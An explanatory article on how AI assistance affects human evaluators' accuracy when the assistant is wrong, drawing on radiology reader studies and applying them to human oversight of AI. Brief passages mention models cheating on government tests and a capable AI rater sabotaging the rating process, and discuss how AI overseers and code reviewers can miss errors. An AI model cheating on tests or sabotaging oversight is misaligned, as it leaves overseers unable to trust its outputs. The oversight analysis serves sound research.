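# AI-assisted evaluators when the assistant is wrong: what clinical studies teach AI oversight

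## What does an overall accuracy figure hide about an AI-assisted evaluator?

An AI-assisted evaluator is a person who judges something with advice from an AI system. In medicine, this could be a radiologist who decides whether to call a patient back after reading a mammogram alongside software that marks the regions it scores as suspicious. In AI development, it could be a rater who decides whether a chatbot's sentence is true with help from another AI system that searches the web, picks out quotations and offers a verdict. The person makes the final decision in both settings, and researchers usually report success as one number, the share of decisions that were correct.

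An overall accuracy figure averages over cases where the AI's advice was right and where it was wrong. If right advice makes a person much more accurate and the AI is right often enough, the average will rise even when wrong advice makes that person much less accurate. This has happened in some clinical studies.

### Terms

The *evaluator* is the person who judges a case or an AI output. The *assistant* is the AI whose advice, critique or evidence the evaluator sees. These two terms are enough for a clinical study, where the evaluator judges a patient's scan. AI oversight adds the *overseen model*, the AI system whose output the evaluator judges. For example, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked online workers (the evaluators) to judge the accuracy of sentences from Google's Gemini (the overseen model). The assistant was a fact-checking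 model the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, look for evidence on each claim and rate the result.

Clinical researchers use a *reader study* to measure the effect of AI assistance. They give clinicians, the "readers", a fixed set of cases whose correct answers a biopsy or an expert panel has already established, and compare the readers' decisions with and without the AI. Afterwards, they can use these reference answers to sort the cases into *assistant-right* cases, where the assistant's verdict was correct, and *assistant-wrong* cases, where it was not. The evaluator's accuracy within each group is a *conditional accuracy*. Evaluators can't sort cases this way while judging them, because they don't have the reference answers.

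*Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion and neglecting evidence against it. Psychologists were studying it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *Over-reliance* is a result, in which the evaluator does worse with a wrong assistant than they would have done alone. To test for it, Jain and colleagues take the sentences that the assistant got wrong and compare the error rate of raters who saw its output with that of raters who worked unaided. The unaided group is essential because the assistant has done no measurable harm if both groups get 40% of those sentences wrong, even though the assisted raters may look gullible when considered alone.

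### Why people check AI with AI, and where

*Amplified oversight* is the use of AI to strengthen human supervision of AI. Many researchers call it scalable oversight, a term for which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as how to use a limited amount of human oversight well during training. Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Jain and colleagues explain that the newer name, amplified oversight, came in because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs.

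AI help is attractive when people lack time or skill, but handing the whole job to an AI overseer has its own weaknesses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. Deceptive inputs may also fool it. Jain and colleagues add that a capable AI rater might sabotage the rating process, and that people remain the authority on what people value. A commenter on a forum post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues about the same research disputed this last point, arguing that if an AI can predict what a human committee would decide, the committee doesn't need to meet. But somebody would first have to show that the predictions are accurate, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking people.

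The DeepMind researchers describe two ways to combine people with AI. In rater assistance, the person sees the AI's critique or partial work before deciding. In hybridization, people and AI raters judge separately, and a rule combines their answers. One rule is *confidence-based routing*, which accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the remaining cases to people. The accuracy problem in this section arises from rater assistance, where the AI's answer can change the person's.

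Laboratories already use this kind of AI help. At OpenAI, an AI code reviewer automatically checks every pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the reviewer was also processing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Many of the changes come from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer, so the model assisting the evaluator can also be the model being overseen. The OpenAI team calls over-reliance "a serious risk" because engineers could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

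Anthropic uses both human and automatic review to examine a new model before release. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, while automatic screening covered 15% of the transcripts from reinforcement learning. The company also inspected more than a million training transcripts by recursive summarization, which condenses text in layers. It then asked another Claude model, Mythos 5, which had access to many internal discussion channels, whether a near-final draft of the alignment assessment misrepresented or omitted anything important. Mythos 5 listed two main shortfalls, one of which was that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents.

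Evaluators use AI assistance largely because there is too much material to review by hand. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI reviewers to help search for cases where models had cheated on its tests, because it judged manual review of every transcript infeasible.

In the arrangement these laboratories document, an AI reads first and a person then decides with its findings in view. The examples do not show that laboratories have adopted more elaborate schemes from the research literature, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. That claim is more plausible if it covers only formal protocols, since a broader reading is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's code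 reviewer.

### Two accuracies inside one

Let *p* be the *assistant error rate*, the share of cases on which the assistant is wrong. Every case is either assistant-right or assistant-wrong, so the evaluator's correct decisions in the two groups add up to all of the correct decisions. Divide by the number of cases and the result is a weighted average:

**overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on assistant-right cases + p × accuracy on assistant-wrong cases**

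An evaluator's overall accuracy is the average of their accuracy on cases the assistant gets right and their accuracy on cases it gets wrong, weighted by the share of each. This is true by definition for any evaluator, assisted or not, regardless of how people use advice. The weights depend only on how often the assistant is right. If it errs on one case in ten, the evaluator's accuracy on the cases it gets right counts nine times as much as their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong.

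An invented example shows the effect on overall accuracy. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 10% of cases. An evaluator working alone is correct on 75% of the cases the assistant gets right and 65% of those it gets wrong. (We can use the assistant's record to sort the cases even when the evaluator never sees its advice.) With the assistant's help, the evaluator is correct on 90% of the first group and 35% of the second. Out of 1,000 cases, the counts are as follows.

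| Invented example | Cases | Correct alone | Correct with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 900 | 675 (75%) | 810 (90%) |
| Assistant wrong | 100 | 65 (65%) | 35 (35%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 845 (84.5%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 84.5%, but accuracy on the cases where the assistant is wrong falls by 30 points. The evaluator used to catch about two in three of the assistant's errors and now catches about one in three.

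If the *conditional gain*, *g*, is the improvement in accuracy on cases where the assistant is right, and the *conditional loss*, *l*, is the drop on cases where it is wrong, then overall accuracy changes by (1 − p) × g − p × l. In the example, *g* is 15 points and *l* is 30 points, so the gain adds 13.5 points, the loss subtracts 3, and overall accuracy rises by 10.5. The loss per case is twice the gain per case, but it has little effect on the total because the assistant is wrong in so few cases. A higher assistant error rate would give the loss more weight, and at p = g/(g + l) the net improvement would fall to zero.

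Readers also can't recover the two conditional accuracies from the overall figure. A rival assistant, also wrong on 10% of cases, might lift the evaluator to about 86.7% on assistant-right cases and leave accuracy on assistant-wrong cases at 65%. Overall accuracy would again be 84.5%. A buyer comparing the two products on that figure would see no difference, although the evaluator would catch 65 assistant errors per thousand cases with the rival and 35 with the original.

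Experiments with real raters have produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 safety-relevant questions and used the most common answer among three raters as the committee's answer. In one condition, Gemini divided each question into subtasks, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater. Committee accuracy was 62.5% without this help and 64.5% with it. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions it got wrong. Gemini's error rate works out to about 37%, so the gain on its correct answers added about 7.3 points to overall accuracy and the loss on its wrong answers removed about 5.3, leaving a net gain of two points.

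Shi and colleagues call their comparisons between conditions observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole difference. They also sorted the questions by the answers Gemini gave when tested on its own, which may differ from the advice a particular rater saw.

Help from an assistant does not always reduce people's accuracy where the assistant is wrong. Xu and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, had low confidence, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The smaller increase was not significant, but there was no sign of a loss. The overall improvement of about ten points is close to the 10.5 in the invented example, although the separate results for cases where the model was right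 and where it was wrong are very different.

### What the person is there for

When the assistant is right, the organisation could have accepted its verdict without paying anyone to check it, and the best an evaluator can do is agree. A human check can turn a wrong outcome into a right one only when the assistant is wrong. All the protection the evaluator adds therefore comes from the cases with the smallest weight in the average.

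Shi and colleagues measure how often, across all questions, a human answer would correct a model error, which they call the opportunity, and how often it would replace a correct model answer with a wrong one, which they call the risk. In the invented example, the evaluator working alone corrects 65 assistant errors per thousand cases and overturns 225 correct verdicts. With help, the evaluator corrects 35 errors and overturns 90 correct verdicts. The apparent progress comes from overturning fewer correct verdicts, since the evaluator also corrects fewer errors.

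In the invented example, accepting every verdict from the assistant would be correct on 90% of cases, while the evaluator is correct on 84.5% with help and 74% without. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the person should be dropped. The case for keeping a human check therefore has to rest on something overall accuracy leaves out, most obviously that some mistakes do more harm than others. Overturning a correct verdict might mean that an engineer rechecks sound code, while accepting a wrong one might mean that sabotaged code goes into use. Help prevents 135 wrongly overturned verdicts but lets 30 more assistant errors through. If an error that gets through does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned verdict, the help does net harm despite raising accuracy by 10.5 points. If the two mistakes are about equally harmful, overall accuracy is a fair guide, and the cases where the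 assistant is wrong need no special treatment.

Everyday use gives little direct evidence about those cases, because nobody has a reference answer to sort them by. Trębacz and colleagues report that engineers change their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's code reviewer. That is good evidence that the comments are often useful, but the figure leaves out defective code that the reviewer passes without comment. The team also chose to accept somewhat fewer detected bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers ignore a noisy tool, and that choice makes silent misses more common. The team reports, without giving a number, that fewer merged changes have later needed bug fixes. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often an engineer working alone would have caught a bug that the reviewer missed.

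## What happened to clinicians when the AI's advice was wrong?

Clinical researchers have the reference answers that OpenAI's engineers lacked. In some of the experiments below the AI made its own mistakes, and in others the researchers wrote the wrong advice. Most of the experiments are in radiology, and many of those are in breast imaging.

Nearly every team reports that clinicians did badly with wrong advice, but the teams use different baselines. Some compare clinicians' accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with right advice, and others compare it to their accuracy with no advice. Only the comparison with no advice gives the conditional loss, *l*, because the gap between right and wrong advice also includes any accuracy the right advice added.

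### Right advice against wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The suggestions were right on all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. The table combines the study's results with the group sizes and experience reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

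| Radiologists | Number | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, radiologists with five months of experience reading mammograms did about as well as colleagues with more than ten years. The difference in skill appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, so a hospital that tested its staff mostly on cases the AI got right would have trouble telling the two groups apart.

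No radiologist in this experiment worked without the AI, a limitation the team acknowledged, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers does not measure how much harm the wrong advice did. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. Still, the suggestions seem to have influenced the ratings. When the system proposed too high a category, inexperienced readers followed it more than very experienced readers did, with a mean bias score of 4.0 against 1.2. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he had expected an effect on less experienced readers but was surprised to see it in highly experienced ones.

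A 2022 experiment with 220 US physicians controlled for case difficulty. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI system called ChestAId. For each physician, the researchers randomly chose two X-rays to pair with wrong advice, so every X-ray was shown with correct advice to some physicians and wrong advice to others. For an X-ray showing a collapsed lung, 153 of the 158 physicians who received correct advice made the correct diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 57 who were told it was pneumonia. Across all eight X-rays, physicians were correct 89% of the time with correct advice and 25% of the time with wrong advice.

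Since the images were the same, the advice must account for nearly all of that 64-point gap. But the physicians recorded a diagnosis only after seeing the advice, so we don't know how much of the gap came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting. If their accuracy without advice would have been 80%, wrong advice lowered it by 55 points and right advice raised it by nine. If it would have been 40%, wrong advice lowered it by 15 points and right advice raised it by 49.

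The harm from wrong advice also varied by case. When physicians were told that pneumonia in the upper right lung was congested veins, 53% still got the diagnosis right, but only 14% did when they were told that a rib fracture was a lung nodule. The rib fracture was already hard to diagnose, and just over half of the physicians identified it even when the advice was correct.

A 2025 trial tested advice from a language model rather than from AI that reads images. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the model's errors misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to advice that contained errors or to error-free advice. That is a fair test of how much harm errors do compared with a flawless assistant, but a hospital deciding whether to introduce the model also needs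 to know how the physicians would have done without it. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, since all of the physicians had it.

### The same clinicians with and without the AI

Other studies did record how clinicians performed unaided. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme interpreted 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial AI product. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything abnormal. They answered before seeing any AI output, again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and once more after seeing its verdict.

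*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) used 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer. Radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan, first without AI and then in three more sessions with sham AI results that the researchers had written. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's blood vessels) on 20 scans, with and without AI marks.

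The next table covers only cases where the AI was wrong. For the aneurysm scans, "correct" means the reader gave a falsely marked scan the lowest suspicion rating.

| Cases the AI got wrong | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancers it missed (Taib and colleagues, medians) | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy breasts it marked (Taib and colleagues, medians) | 21% | 39% |
| Arm and hand X-rays it misjudged (Rainey and colleagues) | 62.3% | 57.5% |
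| Lung cancers it called normal (Bernstein and colleagues) | 97.3% | 67.0% to 79.3% |
| Cancer-free chest X-rays it called abnormal (Bernstein and colleagues) | 48.6% | 14.0% to 19.5% |
| False aneurysm marks, inexperienced readers | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| False aneurysm marks, very experienced readers | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The breast-screening result is the hardest to attribute to inexperienced readers or a simulated AI, because the readers had a median of 14 years' experience and the mistakes came from a real AI. However, the researchers deliberately included many of those mistakes in the test. Fourteen of the 60 mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader found about ten of these cancers without the AI and five or six with it.

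Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the missed cancers, the readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second with the AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the team's interpretation that the readers searched less when the AI had failed to mark the right area. This may partly explain why they detected fewer cancers, but the rate fell by only 6% while detected cancers nearly halved. Some readers may therefore have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

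The same readers did better with the AI on the 14 healthy mammograms that it had wrongly marked. Working alone, they had wanted to recall most of these women for more tests. The software scores each suspicious region out of 100 and displays those that score ten or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software displayed two marks scored at 35 and one at ten. Six of the ten readers marked a false lesion on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. Taib and colleagues classify such marks as false positives, but an experienced reader could reasonably take a score of ten or 35 as reassurance, which would make the advice on these cases less wrong than that label implies.

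Another possible explanation is that the ten readers, who all worked alone first and with the AI second, had become less inclined to recall women by the second round. That would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The gaze data are evidence against this being the full explanation, because the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the AI's suggestions were false.

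Rainey and colleagues found a much smaller loss. After participants saw both the heatmap and the verdict, their accuracy was 13.4 points higher where the AI was right and 4.8 points lower where it was wrong. The gain was statistically significant, but the team doesn't report a significant result for the loss, which is based on 92 final decisions.

The AI in that study had done well in the laboratory but judged only 12 of the 21 examinations correctly. Participants' overall accuracy still rose from 52.2% to 60.6%, partly because the AI tended to be right on the examinations they found harder. Before any feedback, participants were correct 49.2% of the time on examinations the AI got right and 62.3% of the time on those it got wrong. These results may not apply well to a working X-ray department, since 40 of the 94 participants took the survey on a mobile phone.

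Bernstein and colleagues provide the clearest case of advice turning right answers into wrong ones. Radiologists working alone missed almost none of the four cancers that the sham AI would later call normal, but with the AI they missed between a fifth and a third of them. The increase was statistically significant in all three AI sessions. However, the sample was very small. The team excluded one of its six radiologists for seeing through the cover story, and the remaining five each read the four cancers once per session, which gives only 20 readings per session.

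Bernstein and colleagues describe an older experiment with similar results. Alberdi and colleagues tested computer-aided detection, the earlier generation of software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms. When the software missed a cancer, readers using it recognised the cancer 21% of the time, while a separate group reading the same cases without the software recognised it 46% of the time.

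### What made the effect larger or smaller

Wrong advice usually harmed experienced clinicians' performance less. The difference was largest among the aneurysm readers, whose performance fell by 40 points in the inexperienced group, fell from 60.0% to 46.7% in the middle group and did not change in the very experienced group. In Rainey and colleagues' study, students lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. The two groups gained about the same when it was right, 13.0 and 14.7 points.

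The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment rated the supposed AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable for them to follow its advice. Their mistake was to overestimate the AI, which was wrong on nearly a third of the later cases.

The NHS readers were experienced but still lost 32 points on the cancers their AI missed. This may be because experts can inspect and reject a false mark, as with the aneurysms, but have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. Bernstein and colleagues' results fit this explanation poorly, because false alarms misled their radiologists, who had between one and 14 years' experience, about as much as false reassurance did, even when a box showed where the supposed abnormality was.

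Researchers have also varied whether clinicians form an opinion before they see the advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations plus heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. In some cases the radiologist saw the recommendation before reading the mammogram, and in others only after a first reading.

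Radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw it first. When they read the case unaided first, they abandoned a correct impression for the wrong recommendation in 33.9%. The difference was four cases out of 180, so reading unaided first seems to have offered almost no protection. AuntMinnieEurope nevertheless lists an initial unaided reading as part of a safer workflow.

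The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. A radiologist who sees the advice first might have chosen the same wrong category without it, and such coincidences inflate the 36.1%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, has the same problem because it counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. The 33.9% is better evidence of harm, since those radiologists had the right answer and gave it up. Correcting for coincidences would lower only the 36.1%, so reading the images before seeing the advice would have even less of an advantage.

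A first unaided reading may still be worth requiring because it leaves a record. Rainey and colleagues could measure how their AI changed people's answers because everyone had committed to an answer before seeing its output. That commitment might also partly explain why the loss in their study was small, but the team had no group that saw the AI's output first, so they couldn't test this.

How the AI presents its advice also matters, although the results conflict. When Pesapane's team added heatmaps, the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice fell by about half, to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced readers benefited most. The odds of following wrong advice that came first fell by 62% in the raw counts but by 44% in the team's adjusted model. The heatmap session also came last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

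Heatmaps did not help the radiographers as they had helped Pesapane's radiologists. On examinations that showed an abnormality, the radiographers' accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap, and rose to 72% only after they also saw the AI's conclusion. The results may differ because the radiologists could check a stated recommendation against the heatmap, while the radiographers first saw the heatmap without a conclusion.

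The 2022 experiment with US physicians compared two kinds of explanation: a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly informed the advice, and a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians shown boxes went along with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. If the boxes had helped them check the advice, they should have accepted right advice more readily and wrong advice less readily. Physicians rated the two formats about equally useful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the problem.

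Boxes had a different effect in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment. When boxes marked the areas the AI called abnormal, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers it had wrongly cleared, compared with 33.0% without boxes. This is curious because the AI had called those cancers normal, so they had no boxes. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, and the improvement amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

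The same team tested whether keeping a permanent record of the AI's results affects radiologists' decisions. The radiologists went along with 86.0% of the false alarms in the session where they believed the results would stay in the patient's file, and 80.5% in the session where they believed the results would be deleted. The effect is small, about two readings in 40, but it complicates one of Dratsch's proposed safeguards, making users feel accountable for their decisions. This kind of accountability could encourage people to agree with the AI, because a radiologist who overrules a recorded warning and turns out to be wrong has a lot to explain.

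Published work on explanations is just as divided. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 looked at explanations or ways of showing the AI's uncertainty. Researchers reported in 38 of these that such features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, and in 22 that some formats added to mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. The counts overlap because a study could report a benefit from one format and harm from another.

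### Where the studies agree

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in most comparisons with unaided reading, across different kinds of scan and with both real and invented AI. The two exceptions, the healthy mammograms in Taib and colleagues' study and the very experienced aneurysm readers, both involve false alarms. Accuracy fell in every comparison that isolates missed cancers, but there are only three.

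The loss from wrong advice ranged from about five points among the radiographers to 40 among the inexperienced aneurysm readers, too widely for any single figure to represent it. The cases an AI gets wrong also vary in how hard they are for people. Unaided clinicians were right on 21% of such cases in one group and 97% in another. This difference in difficulty partly reflects how researchers chose the cases, since Bernstein's team wrote its AI's errors by hand, while the NHS readers saw a commercial product's mistakes.

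Several of the largest effects come from simulated AI, which let researchers control which cases had errors. Researchers prepared the advice given to the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, those in Bernstein's, and the 220 US physicians. The errors were also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong on 13% of cases in Bernstein's experiment, 25% in the one with US physicians, 30% in Pesapane's altered recommendations, 43% for the radiographers and 47% for the NHS readers.

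This could distort the results in either direction. People who keep seeing mistakes may become suspicious, in which case the experiments understate how readily clinicians would follow a rare error from a system they have learned to trust. Rainey and colleagues saw some of this suspicion, with average trust in the AI falling by 0.7 points on a five-point scale over three examinations. But volunteers also know that no patient will be harmed if they follow the AI, so they may take less care than they would at work.

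Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm comes from "single or design-limited studies" and is too weak to establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence of benefit includes large randomised trials. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard mammogram reading or reading with AI support. Clinicians detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screening rounds, which would probably include tumours missed at screening, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it).

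That is strong evidence that AI support did not cause a large net increase in missed cancers. It does not contradict the losses in the smaller experiments, because the trial's published totals combine gains and losses.

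## How can a study separate harm done by the assistant from cases that were hard anyway?

Sorting cases by whether the AI was right separates the gains from the losses, but the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. A tumour may be faint, or a patient's symptoms may suggest the wrong disease. Evaluators would do badly on such cases even without an assistant, so a low score on assistant-wrong cases does not by itself show that the assistant did harm. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

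### A trial that shows the problem

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, asked 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital to diagnose 16 real patients from written descriptions. An AI system had collected each patient's history and produced a list of ten possible diagnoses. The researchers chose eight cases where the list contained the confirmed diagnosis and eight where it did not. They randomly assigned 11 physicians to see the lists and 11 to read the descriptions alone. Physicians had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if it included the confirmed one.

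| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without the list | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| List contained the diagnosis | 74 of 88 (84.1%) | 64 of 88 (72.7%) | +11 |
| List lacked the diagnosis | 27 of 88 (30.7%) | 34 of 88 (38.6%) | −8 |
| All cases | 101 of 176 (57.4%) | 99 of 176 (56.3%) | +1 |

Physicians who saw the lists scored 53 points lower when the diagnosis was missing from them. Physicians who never saw a list scored 34 points lower on the same cases, so about two-thirds of the gap was not caused by seeing the list. Without this second group, a reader might conclude that bad lists had more than halved the physicians' accuracy.

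For example, the AI listed type 2 diabetes for a 38-year-old with thirst and frequent urination, a textbook presentation, but failed to list a heart attack for a 68-year-old who complained of a cough, diarrhoea and loss of appetite. Both groups of physicians also worked from the history the AI had collected, so gaps in its questioning could have misled them as well as the AI.

The published counts contain a small error. The two figures for physicians without the list add up to 98 correct answers, but the paper gives that group's total as 99. Across both groups, it reports 139 correct answers where the list contained the diagnosis and 61 where it did not. Subtracting the 74 and 27 correct answers from physicians who saw the lists leaves 65 and 34, so the 64 is probably one too low. Correcting it would change the 72.7% in the table to 73.9% and make the gain from a good list ten points.

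Neither the gain nor the loss was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.34). If we treat the answers as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a 22-point loss on the bad lists to a 6-point benefit. The team had calculated that it needed 304 answers to detect a 15-point difference, but each half of the cases supplied only 176. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the bad lists did harm, but it could easily have missed a fairly large loss.

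Harada and colleagues also report that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 7.68 times as high when the AI's list contained it, and they conclude that more accurate AI is critical to making physicians more accurate. But this ratio includes the half of the physicians who never saw a list, so it mostly reflects which cases were easy. A better test of their conclusion is whether seeing the lists widened the gap in accuracy between cases where the list contained the correct diagnosis and cases where it didn't. With the lists, the gap was 19 points wider on the printed figures and 18 points wider on the corrected ones. The correction changes only one answer, but on a rough calculation it moves the result from just inside the usual threshold for significance to just outside it.

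In two oversight experiments, the items the AI got wrong were also harder for unassisted raters. Jain and colleagues examined sentences on which their fact-checking AI had low confidence. Unassisted raters were correct on 71.3% of those the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. The gap was larger in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where unassisted raters scored 43.5% and 19.3%. Xu and colleagues call their results evidence of over-reliance because AI help significantly raised accuracy only where the AI was right. Under Jain and colleagues' definition, the results don't show over-reliance, because accuracy did not fall where the AI was wrong.

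Confounding can also make an AI seem less harmful than it is. Before seeing any AI feedback, the radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so their assisted results alone would have understated the harm.

### What each design measures

Let the gap be accuracy on assistant-right cases minus accuracy on assistant-wrong cases. It follows from the definitions of the conditional gain, *g*, and the conditional loss, *l*, that:

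**gap with the assistant = gap without the assistant + g + l**

In the Japanese trial, 53 is the sum of 34, 11 and 8. A study that only splits its assisted results can measure the 53 but not its three parts. Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment has this limitation, which seems to be common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of methods for measuring reliance on AI, notes that researchers often leave out task difficulty.

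Planting errors doesn't separate the harm done by the assistant from the difficulty of the task if a given task always contains an error or never does. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests features meant to make people think before they accept an AI writing assistant's plan. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Participants judged the AI's work less accurately on those three tasks, but baseline accuracy on them was higher in the statistical model, which adjusted for other factors. The design may work for comparing the features, but it can't show how the errors affected accuracy, because the tasks with errors might have been harder or easier even without them.

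**An unassisted arm on the same cases** lets researchers estimate *g* and *l* separately by subtracting unassisted from assisted accuracy within each group of cases. The estimates are fair only if the people in the two arms are similar. Random assignment makes them similar on average, but with 11 physicians in each arm, chance still put four women in one arm and two in the other. Using the same people in both arms avoids that problem but introduces practice and memory effects.

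The two arms should also run at the same time. Jain and colleagues had unassisted raters judge the same 1,918 sentences in two rounds, and average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool of raters gained practice. They ran a new unassisted group alongside most of their assisted ones. However, for one of their main results, they compared assisted ratings from a later round with unassisted ratings from the first. In that comparison, accuracy with confidence-based routing was 91.3% using assisted raters and 89.3% using unassisted raters, and practice may explain part of the difference.

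Even with an unassisted arm, researchers have to split the results by whether the assistant was right or wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that only compare the joint accuracy of a person and an AI with that of the person alone, which gives an overall figure without that split.

**Judgements recorded before and after people see the AI's answer** show who changed their mind. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each user faced 30 problems with an AI that was right on 71% or 64% of them, depending on the version. The paper measured over-reliance as the share of cases where the AI was wrong and the user switched to its answer, out of all cases where the AI was wrong. This does not count users who had already made the same mistake on their own.

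Such coincidences are common. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021), a further analysis of the Japanese trial, counted how many of the physicians' diagnoses appeared on the AI's list. In cases where the list lacked the right answer, 56.1% of diagnoses were on the list when physicians had seen it and 39.9% when they had not, so about seven in ten of the matches would probably have occurred without it. Across all 16 cases, seeing the list raised the share of matching diagnoses from 52.5% to 79.3% among interns. Among attending physicians, who have finished their training, the share rose only from 56.4% to 63.7%, which could be due to chance.

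Counting switches can also exaggerate harm. When a task has several possible answers, a person may replace one wrong answer with another, which counts as over-reliance but leaves accuracy unchanged. To estimate *l*, researchers should count the people who moved from a right answer to a wrong one and subtract those who moved the other way. Some people will change their answers on a second look even without advice, so the study also needs a group that gets only the second look. The result applies to evaluators who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's verdict, and may not apply when the verdict is on the screen from the start.

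A study can remove differences in case difficulty by **randomly assigning right or wrong advice on the same case**. The 2022 X-ray experiment with 220 US physicians did this. Accuracy is *g* + *l* lower with wrong advice than with right advice, where *g* is the gain from right advice and *l* is the loss from wrong advice. Adding a third group that sees the case without advice lets the study measure each separately.

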